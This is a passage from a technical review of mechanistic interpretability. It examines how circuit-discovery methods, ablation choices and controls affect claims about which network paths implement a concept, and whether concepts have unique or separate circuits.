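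Even in a network compiled from a known program, the right path depends on how a part is removed. Miller and colleagues tested this on the small compiled model that computes the fraction of *x*'s so far. One of its edges carries the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing this edge's signal with its value on another input changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Setting the signal to zero destroys the positions, so the circuit does need the edge under zero ablation. An earlier study had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with values from other inputs, and none of its three methods fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues matched the definition of the correct circuit to the ablation used in the search, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

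### When faithfulness prefers the worse path

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness at least ranks paths correctly. They compared pairs of equal-sized paths, measuring faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts. On another set, they counted how often each path gave the full model's answer (or the correct answer, for a task comparing years) while the removed connections carried values from other prompts. A pair is misranked if the path with the better faithfulness score does worse on the second set.

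The table shows results for the paths that four search methods found on four tasks in pretrained language models. The gap is how many percentage points worse, on average, the preferred path in a misranked pair did on the second set. The ablations in the table are the ones used for the faithfulness score.

| Search method | Misranked, resample ablation | Gap | Misranked, zero ablation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
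| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Learned edge masks | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

Tossing a coin would misrank half of the pairs that aren't tied, so zero ablation is a poor guide to which path to choose.

The resample ablation results are less alarming than the percentages make them seem. The second set had 100 prompts, so a couple of them can account for a gap of one or two points. KL divergence also compares all the probabilities, while the second measure covers only the answer, so one path can be closer on the probabilities and the other on the answers without either being clearly worse.

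The gaps under zero ablation can be much larger. Geng and colleagues also made paths by swapping parts in and out of known circuits. For these paths, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of the pairs on the year comparisons, with an average gap of 25.5 points. But the second measure always uses resample ablation, so part of this disagreement comes from the difference between two kinds of ablation, as we would expect from Miller and colleagues' results.

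Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. Once connections are removed, the remaining parts receive combinations of signals that never occur in the full model, and some paths happen to work better than others with these signals. To test this, they restored the normal signals of some of the removed connections in 100 misranked pairs. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, and the reversal also held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

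They tried up to 50 different restorations per pair, and they note that the restored signals may supply information that the path wouldn't compute by itself. The experiment is good evidence that the replacement signals contribute to the misranking, but it doesn't provide a better score. It also measures only answers, and two paths can give the same answers by different means. To address the dependence on ablation, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several checks instead of one number.

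### Comparing with random weights

Random networks contain good subnetworks, so requiring a search to find nothing in an untrained network would be too strict. Researchers can instead run the same search at the same sparsity on the trained and untrained networks and attribute only the difference to training. Cao and colleagues used this kind of control on BERT, and it supported their parsing masks much more strongly than their part-of-speech masks.

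Some methods clearly separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaningful features in the raw activations of language models. With random weights, its method found none of 175 features in two models and 11 of 175 in a third. Other methods do worse. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many rarely active features. Features from random transformers got interpretability scores surprisingly close to those from trained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It argues that researchers should test an explanation against specific alternatives, not just repeat the analysis on new samples.

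The strength of the control depends on how its random weights are drawn. In Ramanujan and colleagues' Wide ResNet-50, weights drawn from a normal distribution gave an accuracy of 68.0%, while weights of equal size and random sign gave 73.3%. A bad choice of distribution will make training look more important than it is. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would avoid part of this problem, because it preserves their sizes and signs.

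A random-weight control can also miss paths that the search assembles from features the network has learned. Mallya and colleagues' car masks depended on features from ImageNet training, so they would probably easily outperform masks on a random network, even though the original network couldn't name car models. The nonsense task might also pass this control, because the trained model already distinguishes male from female names. Running a nonsense task in the trained network is therefore a useful second control. If the search needs as many nodes for a real concept as for an arbitrary one, the path is weak evidence that the network has a mechanism for the real concept.

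### Training on the model's own answers

Bhaskar et al. and Zhang train their masks to reproduce the full model's answers instead of the correct ones. This rules out the nonsense task, because the full model doesn't answer "is" after a male name.

But a path can match the model's answers while computing them differently. When the two names have opposite genders, the wrong pronoun rule gives the same pronoun as the model on most prompts, so a mask trained to imitate the model on these prompts could still learn that rule. Such training can also let a silent unit into the path if the unit produces the right output once the mask has removed whatever was suppressing it.

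### Removing parts by random amounts

The earlier example of a silent unit, with D = ReLU(A − 2B) and y = B + D, suggests a stricter test. A and B are both 1, and the path made of A and D gives the right output of 1 when B is gone. Suppose that, instead of removing B completely, we multiply it by a number *r* between 0 and 1. With A and D intact, the output is

y = r + ReLU(1 − 2r)

This is 1 when *r* is 0 or 1, but only 0.5 when *r* is 0.5. The path works if B is fully absent or fully present, and fails in between. A path made of B alone gives 1 however much of A and D we restore, so this test favours the unit that produces the output in the full network.

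*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) builds this idea into the search. It estimates an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each part on each input, then multiplies the part by a random number between *g* and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays intact, while a part with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from absent to fully present. Training requires the output to stay the same whichever numbers are drawn.

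Random amounts may rarely hit the most damaging combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore use an adversary, a second search for the amounts that damage the output most. Their standard, which they call mechanistic faithfulness, requires any set of parts that includes the important ones to be sufficient. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

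Unlike most path searches, these methods split each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, and learn those matrices along with their importances. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), an earlier paper on this approach, argues that ordinary masks favour mechanisms that line up with single weights or neurons. If a mechanism is spread across many neurons that also do other things, no choice of whole neurons will isolate it. But researchers can use the same random or adversarial ablations to test an ordinary path.

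This test catches several of the failures above:

- **Invented abilities.** The full network is itself one of the larger sets that contain the path, and it doesn't do the nonsense task, so a nonsense path fails.
- **Cancellation.** If two removed parts push the answer in opposite directions, removing both may do no harm, but restoring only one will change the answer.
- **Amplification by LayerNorm.** Restoring some of the removed parts changes LayerNorm's scaling, so a path can't rely on the extra amplification it gets when they are all missing.

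The adversarial test doesn't catch the wrong pronoun rule if the researcher uses only prompts on which both rules agree, because restoring the nodes for the right rule won't change the answer on those prompts. The test can also be too strict. If the adversary can choose different ablation amounts for every input, it can combine small, meaningless effects until even a good path fails. Researchers who use this method therefore make the adversary choose one ablation for a whole batch of inputs.

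### New inputs and tests of necessity

The same-gender prompts revealed the wrong pronoun rule, but no new prompt with only one name would reveal that the attention head had stopped locating the name. A prompt with two names might, because a head that attends equally to every token would mix information about both names.

A test of necessity can detect a path that works by itself but plays no part in the full network. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that algorithms based on activation patching tend to find circuits that are neither faithful nor complete. Their method, DiscoGP, therefore makes necessity part of the search. Wei and colleagues later used DiscoGP on speech models.

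Damage to the full model is hard to interpret, though. The researcher who designed the nonsense task measured how much removing each node from the full model raised the loss, then checked whether the paths included the 20 most damaging nodes. All the paths did poorly, but many of the nodes they missed had no recognisable function, and the researcher suspected that these nodes merely keep other activations in their normal range.

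In the example with the silent unit, removing A and D from the full network leaves the output at 1, so a necessity test correctly rejects the path made of A and D. Removing B also leaves the output at 1, because D becomes active and produces the output instead. The test therefore also rejects B, although B produces the whole output in the intact network.

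## Is there one path for a concept, or are there many?

The silent unit D is a backup, like the backup heads in GPT-2, because it takes over when B is removed. A network can also be redundant because it has parallel parts that are active at the same time. In the three-unit network, the tied units A and B are both active on every crocodile, and either is enough on its own. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by running the intact network, where a backup is nearly silent and a parallel part is active. In both cases, the network should still be able to do the task after one path is removed.

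Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, claim that language models normally have several separate paths for a task, all present at once. They trained edge masks on GPT-2 for the name task, setting removed edges to zero. After finding one path, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

overlap penalty = λ_o · (1 / number of edges in the model) · Σ σ(ℓ_e), summed over the edges *e* of the first path

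The two paths have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of about 32,500. Both produced the right name in every sentence, yet they share only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

However, when Chen and colleagues removed the first path and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. The remaining edges included 1,193 of the second path's 1,289. If the second path ran in parallel with the first, it should have taken over. Perhaps both paths depend on the 96 edges they share, or perhaps the second path works only when everything outside it is switched off. So GPT-2's weights contain two nearly separate sets of edges that can do the task, but it is unclear whether GPT-2 uses both.

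Chen and colleagues found a path with only three edges. None of the three was essential, because the search still found good paths when it couldn't use one of them. Three edges may be enough because each sentence contains the wrong name twice and the right name once, so a path can reach 100% just by lowering the score of any repeated name.

### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

Repeated searches in GPT-2 can reveal some of the alternatives, but never all. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to test every candidate. One network learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three units each, so it had only 18 weights.

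Méloux and colleagues ran each possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that made no errors. Some of these may be smaller circuits with harmless extra parts, since the count includes every circuit that works. But they report that preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

Even a single circuit can have many interpretations. Méloux and colleagues interpreted each unit as a logic gate by treating low activations as 0 and high ones as 1. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if the cutoff between low and high is set between 0 and 1, and AND if it is set between 1 and 2. Both interpretations fit the unit's activations perfectly, and each leads to different interpretations of the next layer. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations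 each.

These readings only have to fit the activations, but experiments on the network also leave many possible readings. Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they copied the units' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

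The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median network had 38 combinations of circuit and reading with two units per hidden layer, and about 910,000 with five. But networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, so it's hard to say which effect would be stronger.

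Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could list circuits only for its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 that worked. Each one, joined to the intact earlier layers, gives a working circuit for the whole network. Multiple working circuits therefore occur outside logic puzzles too, although this count comes from a very small part of the network.

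### Every subset of twelve neurons

The company Goodfire published an example from Qwen3-32B in which removing 18 neurons changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, then asked how many of the neurons in such a group are needed, and whether other neurons would work just as well. Listing every circuit in a language model is impossible, but Yavuz listed every subset of a small group of neurons.

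Yavuz used smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counts as flipped if the model then scores "Simba" higher than "Scar".

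Yavuz chose the neurons by their individual effects, some measured and some estimated from slopes, rather than by training a mask, so the results apply to groups of influential neurons, which needn't form a complete path. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

| Model | Questions that all 12 neurons flip | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with disjoint subsets that each flip the answer |
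|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Two subsets are disjoint if they have no neuron in common. If two disjoint subsets can each flip an answer, neither is necessary for the flip. Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the margin between the two answers' scores. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This finding is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the questions differ in other ways.

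Simple arithmetic could produce the same link. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so suppose each of the 12 lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three disjoint sets of four. If the margin is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so disjoint subsets may be interchangeable contributions to one sum rather than separate mechanisms. Finding no disjoint subsets wouldn't show that the path is unique either, because the model may have suitable neurons outside the 12.

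An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks and still carry little information about the concept. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The reduction carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin barely changed.

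The neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model depends on for all the questions. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carry information about Paris or any other specific answer. In 8 of 10 questions, the group also contained disjoint subsets that each had at least half of its effect, but it would be a mistake to count these as alternative paths for "the capital of France".

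In the two-step questions, the groups do depend on the question, since they had much weaker effects when Yavuz applied them to other questions. But activations from an unrelated question also lowered the margin substantially, so part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba". Yavuz describes the results as pilot-scale, with at most 11 questions per model.

### Different words, same sentence form

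If a search finds a different path for new examples of a concept, the network may process them differently from the original examples, or the search may have picked another of several equivalent paths.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, separated these possibilities with a copying task in which the model should predict D after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C". They kept the task the same but drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control with natural word frequencies. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, using new samples each time, which gave 75 circuits.

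Circuits for different bands shared only slightly fewer edges than circuits for the same band. To test whether the edges specific to a band helped that band in particular, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the edges found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose in that condition and in the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gained in the edges' own condition | Accuracy gained in the other conditions |
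|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones, while adding the same number of random edges gained at most 3 points. The small advantage for rare words disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also reduced the circuits in the three largest models to almost no accuracy, so there was little left to compare.

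The edges common to all five conditions are a poor summary of what the circuits share. In Pythia-1.4B, they reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70M. We would expect this if the model has interchangeable edges. If every circuit needs either edge A or edge B, some searches may keep A and others B, so neither edge would be common to all five conditions.

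The shared edges also fit a known two-step mechanism. One kind of attention head records which word came before each word, so the position of D stores the fact that C preceded it. A later kind, called an induction head, attends from the final C to that position and copies D. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern expected of induction heads were part of the common core.

To check that their test doesn't always find a single mechanism, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules: copy from the prompt after one cue, and answer from a memorised table after another. They confirmed by ablation that six models used different components for the two rules. In these models, circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in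 small models built to have them.

Makou and colleagues conclude that the search is unstable and that several circuits can do the same job. They don't claim that the model has several independent routes, because testing that would require ablating more than one circuit. Removing any one circuit reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero, so no complete spare route remained. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found that circuits with different edges worked across bands.

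### Different sentence forms

Changing the form of the sentence has a much larger effect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) examines variation between samples of sentences, between phrasings, and between individual sentences.

They found that better scoring can reduce the variation between samples. EAP-IG gives the slopes at its *K* steps equal weight, while their method, CEAP, weights each slope by how much the activation changed in that step:

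EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) · Σ slope_k

CEAP score = Σ slope_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there. If the slope is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second, EAP-IG gives a score of 1 and CEAP gives 2. The correct score is 2, because all of the change happened while the slope was 2. Circuits found from different samples of 1,000 sentences overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more.

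Better scoring didn't remove the differences between phrasings. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Noise can't easily explain this pattern, because it would also have made circuits differ within a group.

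Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways. That would make it harder to control a model by editing the circuit for a task. In one case, they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

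These results are compatible with those of Makou and colleagues, who changed the words but kept their arrangement. However, Wu and colleagues mainly compare which edges the circuits contain, and circuits with different edges can still perform the same function. An overlap near zero is much stronger evidence of separate paths than an overlap of 0.37, but systematically testing whether the circuits for one group of templates work on the other would be more conclusive.

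The variation between individual sentences is less worrying. Wu and colleagues found that the worst faithfulness scores usually came from sentences on which the full model had almost no preference, so dividing by that preference inflated small differences.

### What a guarantee of stability covers

Anani and colleagues try to find a path that won't change when someone edits the examples. For a class such as crocodiles, they delete each picture with a probability of 60%, run an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify that a channel is in the circuit if they can be confident that more than 95% of such searches would keep it, and that it's out if they can be confident that more than 95% would omit it. Otherwise they abstain and leave the channel out of the circuit.

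The guarantee rests on a simple observation. Suppose someone changes *r* of the pictures. Whenever the random deletion happens to remove all of them, the search sees the same pictures as before and casts the same vote. If *p* is the deletion probability, this happens in a share p^r of the searches, so a channel's share of the votes can fall by at most 1 − p^r. A share above the threshold τ therefore stays above one half as long as

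τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5, which gives r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one picture. With larger sets of examples, Anani and colleagues can delete a larger share of them and cover up to 59 changes.

They describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged by such edits, but the formula only rules out a reversal of a channel's majority vote. One new picture could lower a channel's votes from 100% to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so a fresh run could abstain and drop the channel.

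Certification produced smaller circuits. On the name task in GPT-2, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for the ordinary method. For digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the excluded channels responded to hands and wrists. However, the network may well use wrists as evidence for a watch, so a channel that is unstable across samples may still help it recognise the class.

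A stable circuit also needn't be the only one. If components A and B are interchangeable and the search always picks A, then A gets every vote, even though B would have worked just as well. If the search picks each half the time, the method abstains on both, and the certified circuit may lack something the task needs. The guarantee also doesn't cover a wholesale change of examples, such as replacing crocodiles on land with crocodiles in water. In experiments, Anani and colleagues found their circuits more stable than ordinary ones under such shifts, but they say the guarantee itself is relative to the chosen examples and edits.

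### Does an explanation have to be unique?

The XOR network is the best evidence that an explanation fails when there are many paths. If one researcher concludes that a unit computes OR and another concludes, with equal support, that it computes AND, neither can claim to have found out how the network works. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a justification for each part an explanation leaves out. Some of the 85 circuits might fail such a test, but nobody knows whether only one would pass.

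The copying circuits support a more general explanation, because they differ in their edges but share the heads that find the earlier sequence and copy the next word. A researcher can describe that mechanism without claiming that any particular edge is essential. This explanation makes testable predictions, such as that circuits found with rare words will also work on common ones. Méloux and colleagues also mention a more pragmatic position, on which an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network does and lets us control it. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions.

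The second approach seems right when the alternatives share a mechanism, but researchers have to show that they do. If the alternatives share only the right answer, a more general explanation just repeats what the network does. If different phrasings use circuits that barely overlap, it may be better to divide the concept. Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of inputs that use the same circuit. By that definition, subject–verb agreement might be several tasks.

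How much the alternative paths matter also depends on the researcher's goal. A researcher studying how a model copies a sequence can ignore which of several equivalent edges carries the signal, but deleting a fact requires finding every path that can still produce it.

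## Do different concepts have separate paths?

Deleting one fact also damages any others that depend on the same weights. Researchers check for this by measuring how much two paths overlap, or by removing one path and seeing whether only its concept fails.

An overlap means little without a chance level. If two masks keep shares *p* and *q* of a network's parts at random, their expected overlap is roughly

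chance overlap = p·q / (p + q − p·q)

Two random masks overlap by 0.005 if each keeps 1% of the weights, by 0.33 if each keeps half, and by 0.82 if each keeps 90%. Real paths also tend to concentrate in certain layers, which raises their overlap even if they have nothing else in common. A fair comparison therefore uses random masks that keep as many parts in each layer as the real paths do.

A difference in size between two paths limits their overlap too. If one path has 100 weights and all of them are also in a path of 400, the overlap is only 0.25. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller path, which gives 1 in this case.

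### Addition and multiplication in one network

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers below 100 and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. One network was feedforward, with each layer feeding the next, and the other was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Csordás and colleagues then froze the weights, trained one mask on addition and another on multiplication, and tested each mask and its inverse.

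| Weights kept | Feedforward, addition | Feedforward, multiplication | LSTM, addition | LSTM, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition mask | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| All but the addition mask | 13% | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| Multiplication mask | 1% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| All but the multiplication mask | 20% | 17% | 1% | 2% |

Each mask performs its own operation and fails at the other. This half of the test is weak evidence of complete separation, because the sparsity penalty removes anything not needed for the training examples. With the addition mask, the feedforward network tends to add the numbers even when the input is a multiplication problem.

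The inverted masks, which remove the weights one operation uses, are more informative. In the feedforward network, multiplication still partly works without addition's weights, but addition mostly fails without multiplication's. In the LSTM, removing either set makes both operations fail. The removed weights include the ones both operations share, so inverted masks can't show whether the rest of each path is separate.

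The two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, which makes sense because both operations use the same input digits and the same outputs. The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.26. The proportion of shared weights also changed with network size, so it doesn't depend only on the two operations.

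### Specialising and reusing

Csordás and colleagues distinguish two properties that a well-organised network might have: specialisation, which means using different weights for different functions, and reuse, which means using the same weights whenever it needs the same function. They conclude that ordinary networks tend to specialise but not to reuse weights.

The evidence against reuse comes from an experiment in which a network adds two separate pairs of numbers. The LSTM learned addition twice, in almost independent sets of weights. The feedforward network did much the same. With the first pair's weights removed, it scored 20% on that pair and 94% on the second. Csordás and colleagues gave the feedforward network one pair at a time, so it could have used the same hidden weights for both.

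They also checked that their search can find shared weights. In a trained network, they copied the first pair's input and output weights to the second pair, so the hidden layers received the same signals for either pair. The search then found that the two pairs shared almost all of their hidden-layer weights.

They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a network has no separate mechanism for moving data around. To send both pairs of numbers through one adder, the network would need to bring the pairs into the same form, using weights that also transform the numbers. On this account, overlap depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. This would explain why addition and multiplication with the same inputs and outputs share more weights than two identical additions with separate ones.

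A network can also use different weights for the same concept in different contexts. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on all the SCAN commands, then trained a mask on a set in which "jump" appears only by itself. The masked network did much worse on commands such as "jump twice". The mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump action. The network therefore seems to use some of these weights only when "jump" is combined with other words, so a path found from "jump" alone would miss them.

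### Two skills within one task

Lepori and colleagues asked whether a network that needs two skills for one task handles them in separate parts. In one of their odd-one-out tasks, three of the four pictures show one shape inside another and touching it. The fourth breaks this rule, so the network has to check both "inside" and "contact".

To find the path for "inside", Lepori and colleagues froze the network and trained a mask on a simpler rule in which only being inside matters. They tested the masked network on two sets of pictures. In one set, the odd picture breaks only the "inside" part of the full rule, and in the other it breaks only the "contact" part. If the skills are separate, the path should do better on the first set, and the network with the path removed should do better on the second.

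They ran this test on two image networks, ResNet-50 and the larger Wide ResNet-50, with three pairs of skills drawn from "inside", "contact" and "number". They also tested BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on whether a subject and its verb, or a pronoun and the noun it refers to, are singular or plural. The table shows how many results were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Network | Skills tested | Path does better on its own skill | Removing the path affects the two skills differently |
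|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| BERT-Small | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Every path did better on its target skill than on the other, but this is weak evidence that the skills have separate paths. Lepori and colleagues also found such paths when they ran the same search on untrained networks. For ResNet-50, the performance gap between the two skills didn't differ significantly between trained and untrained networks.

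The removal results are better evidence, but they are mixed. In ResNet-50, removal separated "inside" from "number" in both directions but didn't clearly separate "inside" from "contact". In networks trained on "number" and "contact", removing the contact path mainly affected contact, while removing the number path showed no clear preference. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these networks handle contact in a small, separate subnetwork and number more diffusely. But in two of the three networks, the contact paths were not small. Their masks kept 6 to 8 million weights, while the number masks kept fewer than 0.7 million. The difference in size may be because the searches began masking at different layers.

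Lepori and colleagues also compared the effects of removing a path from trained and untrained networks. The effects differed significantly for the same three ResNet-50 skills and for all four BERT skills. However, an untrained network hasn't learned either skill, so removing a path can't destroy a learned ability. They had also chosen the search settings to separate the skills in the trained networks, then reused those settings on the untrained ones. A stricter control would remove an equal number of other weights from the trained network.

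BERT language models that started from pretrained weights separated the skills more reliably than those trained from scratch. Pretraining showed no clear benefit for the vision model ResNet-50, but Lepori and colleagues had pretrained it on their own pictures of shapes, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining on a broad range of images. They also tried vision transformers, but none learned any of the tasks well enough to test.

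### Why the two studies lean different ways

Csordás and colleagues present their results as a failure of modularity, while Lepori and colleagues present theirs as evidence for it, mainly because they emphasise different properties. Lepori and colleagues test for specialisation, meaning whether two different skills use separate weights. Csordás and colleagues also find some specialisation, but their negative conclusion is mostly about reuse. Lepori and colleagues don't test reuse, for example by checking whether a network that needs "inside" in two places uses the same weights for both.

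Researchers also set different standards for separation. Lepori and colleagues look for a difference between the two skills after removal, even if both get worse. By that standard, the feedforward network's addition path is separate, because removing it leaves multiplication 56 points ahead of addition. Csordás and colleagues emphasise that multiplication also fell, from 100% to 69%. The 56-point difference may matter most to someone studying how a network is organised, but the 31-point drop in multiplication matters to anyone who wants to delete addition safely.

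### Shared and separate parts in image networks

One might expect image classes to share most of the network's parts, since every class needs edges, colours and textures. Csordás and colleagues looked for the parts that only one class needs. They trained one mask on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and ten more masks, each with a different class left out. For those ten, they kept the output layer's mask from the training on all classes, so that the network could still give the missing label.

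In a small convolutional network, leaving out a class reduced accuracy on that class by 40% to 60% and barely affected the others. The network often labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Without the weights specific to cats, it got better at recognising dogs. The results were similar in ResNet-110, a much deeper network.

Some of this drop may come from the search for the mask. Training a mask without airplanes can lower the loss by making the label "airplane" less likely on every picture, since that label is never correct for the training pictures. Accuracy on airplanes could then fall even if the mask keeps the weights that detect them.

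Zhang measured how much the class paths overlap in larger models. In DeiT-III, whose class paths come from masks trained on the model's own decisions, 2.66% of the nodes appear in at least 90 of the 100 paths. That is about 2,000 nodes, equal to 18% of an average path. For random paths with the same number of nodes at each place in the model, the figure is 0.19%, so the shared core is about 14 times larger than expected by chance.

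The remaining nodes needn't belong to a single class, since a node in 89 of the 100 paths would still fall outside the core. But much of each path is specific to its class. In the repair test described earlier, restoring the alligator path undid 79% of the fall in that class's log-probability, while restoring other classes' paths undid 28%.

Related classes have slightly more overlap in their paths. Zhang sorted the classes into 13 groups by meaning and found that the average overlap was 0.023 higher within a group than between groups. The 95% interval, 0.013 to 0.033, excludes zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of classes.

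In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska and colleagues used paths of edges and also found more overlap between related classes. Their search compares each photograph with a copy whose object is replaced with plausible background. Removed edges carry signals from the copy, so a path has to supply information about the object but not the background. Two classes that share only a blue sky should therefore gain little overlap from it. With Zhang's averages, a path may have to supply the background too, so the two studies don't measure quite the same kind of similarity.

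Żukowska and colleagues also simplify the graph in a way that could raise the overlap. They give all the attention heads in a block a single input node, which greatly reduces the number of edges to test. If the paths for two classes carry the same signal to different heads in a block, they will appear to share an edge.

In AlexNet, the overlap between any two of the category paths that Andrade and Konkle studied ranges from under 1% to over 99%. An average overlap can therefore hide the difference between pairs that share almost no connections and pairs that share nearly all of them.

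### Modular wiring does not separate the classes

Separate concepts might be identifiable from the wiring alone, as groups of units with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Zhang tested this by dividing the units of each MLP block into such groups and comparing the result with copies of the network whose weights had been shuffled. A larger gap between the real network and its shuffled copies means more modular wiring.

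The table shows the gap for the original DeiT-III and for two versions that Zhang pruned with Wanda and then retrained on the correct labels.

| Model | Modularity gap | Shared core as a share of the average class path |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 17.7% |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.54 | 18.4% |
| 90% of weights removed | 1.03 | 19.7% |

Pruning nearly quadrupled the gap but did not make the class paths any more separate. The clusters in the wiring must therefore reflect something other than a division by class. A diagram of strongly connected groups doesn't show what each group does, so that has to be tested separately.

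### A class can contain several concepts

Separating the paths of different concepts is difficult partly because a class often mixes smaller concepts. A photograph of an airplane may contain wings, windows and blue sky, and the network can use all of them as evidence. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) therefore looks for several circuits behind a single image, each tied to a finer concept in that image.

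A shared blue background could explain why airplanes and ships share some of their evidence. A single overlap score combines that background with parts that may be entirely separate, such as detectors for wings and hulls. Two class paths can therefore overlap substantially even if no single general-purpose detector serves both classes. Separate searches for "blue background", "wing" and "hull" would be more useful than one search per class, if the researcher has inputs that vary these features independently.

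### Why shared units resist clean removal

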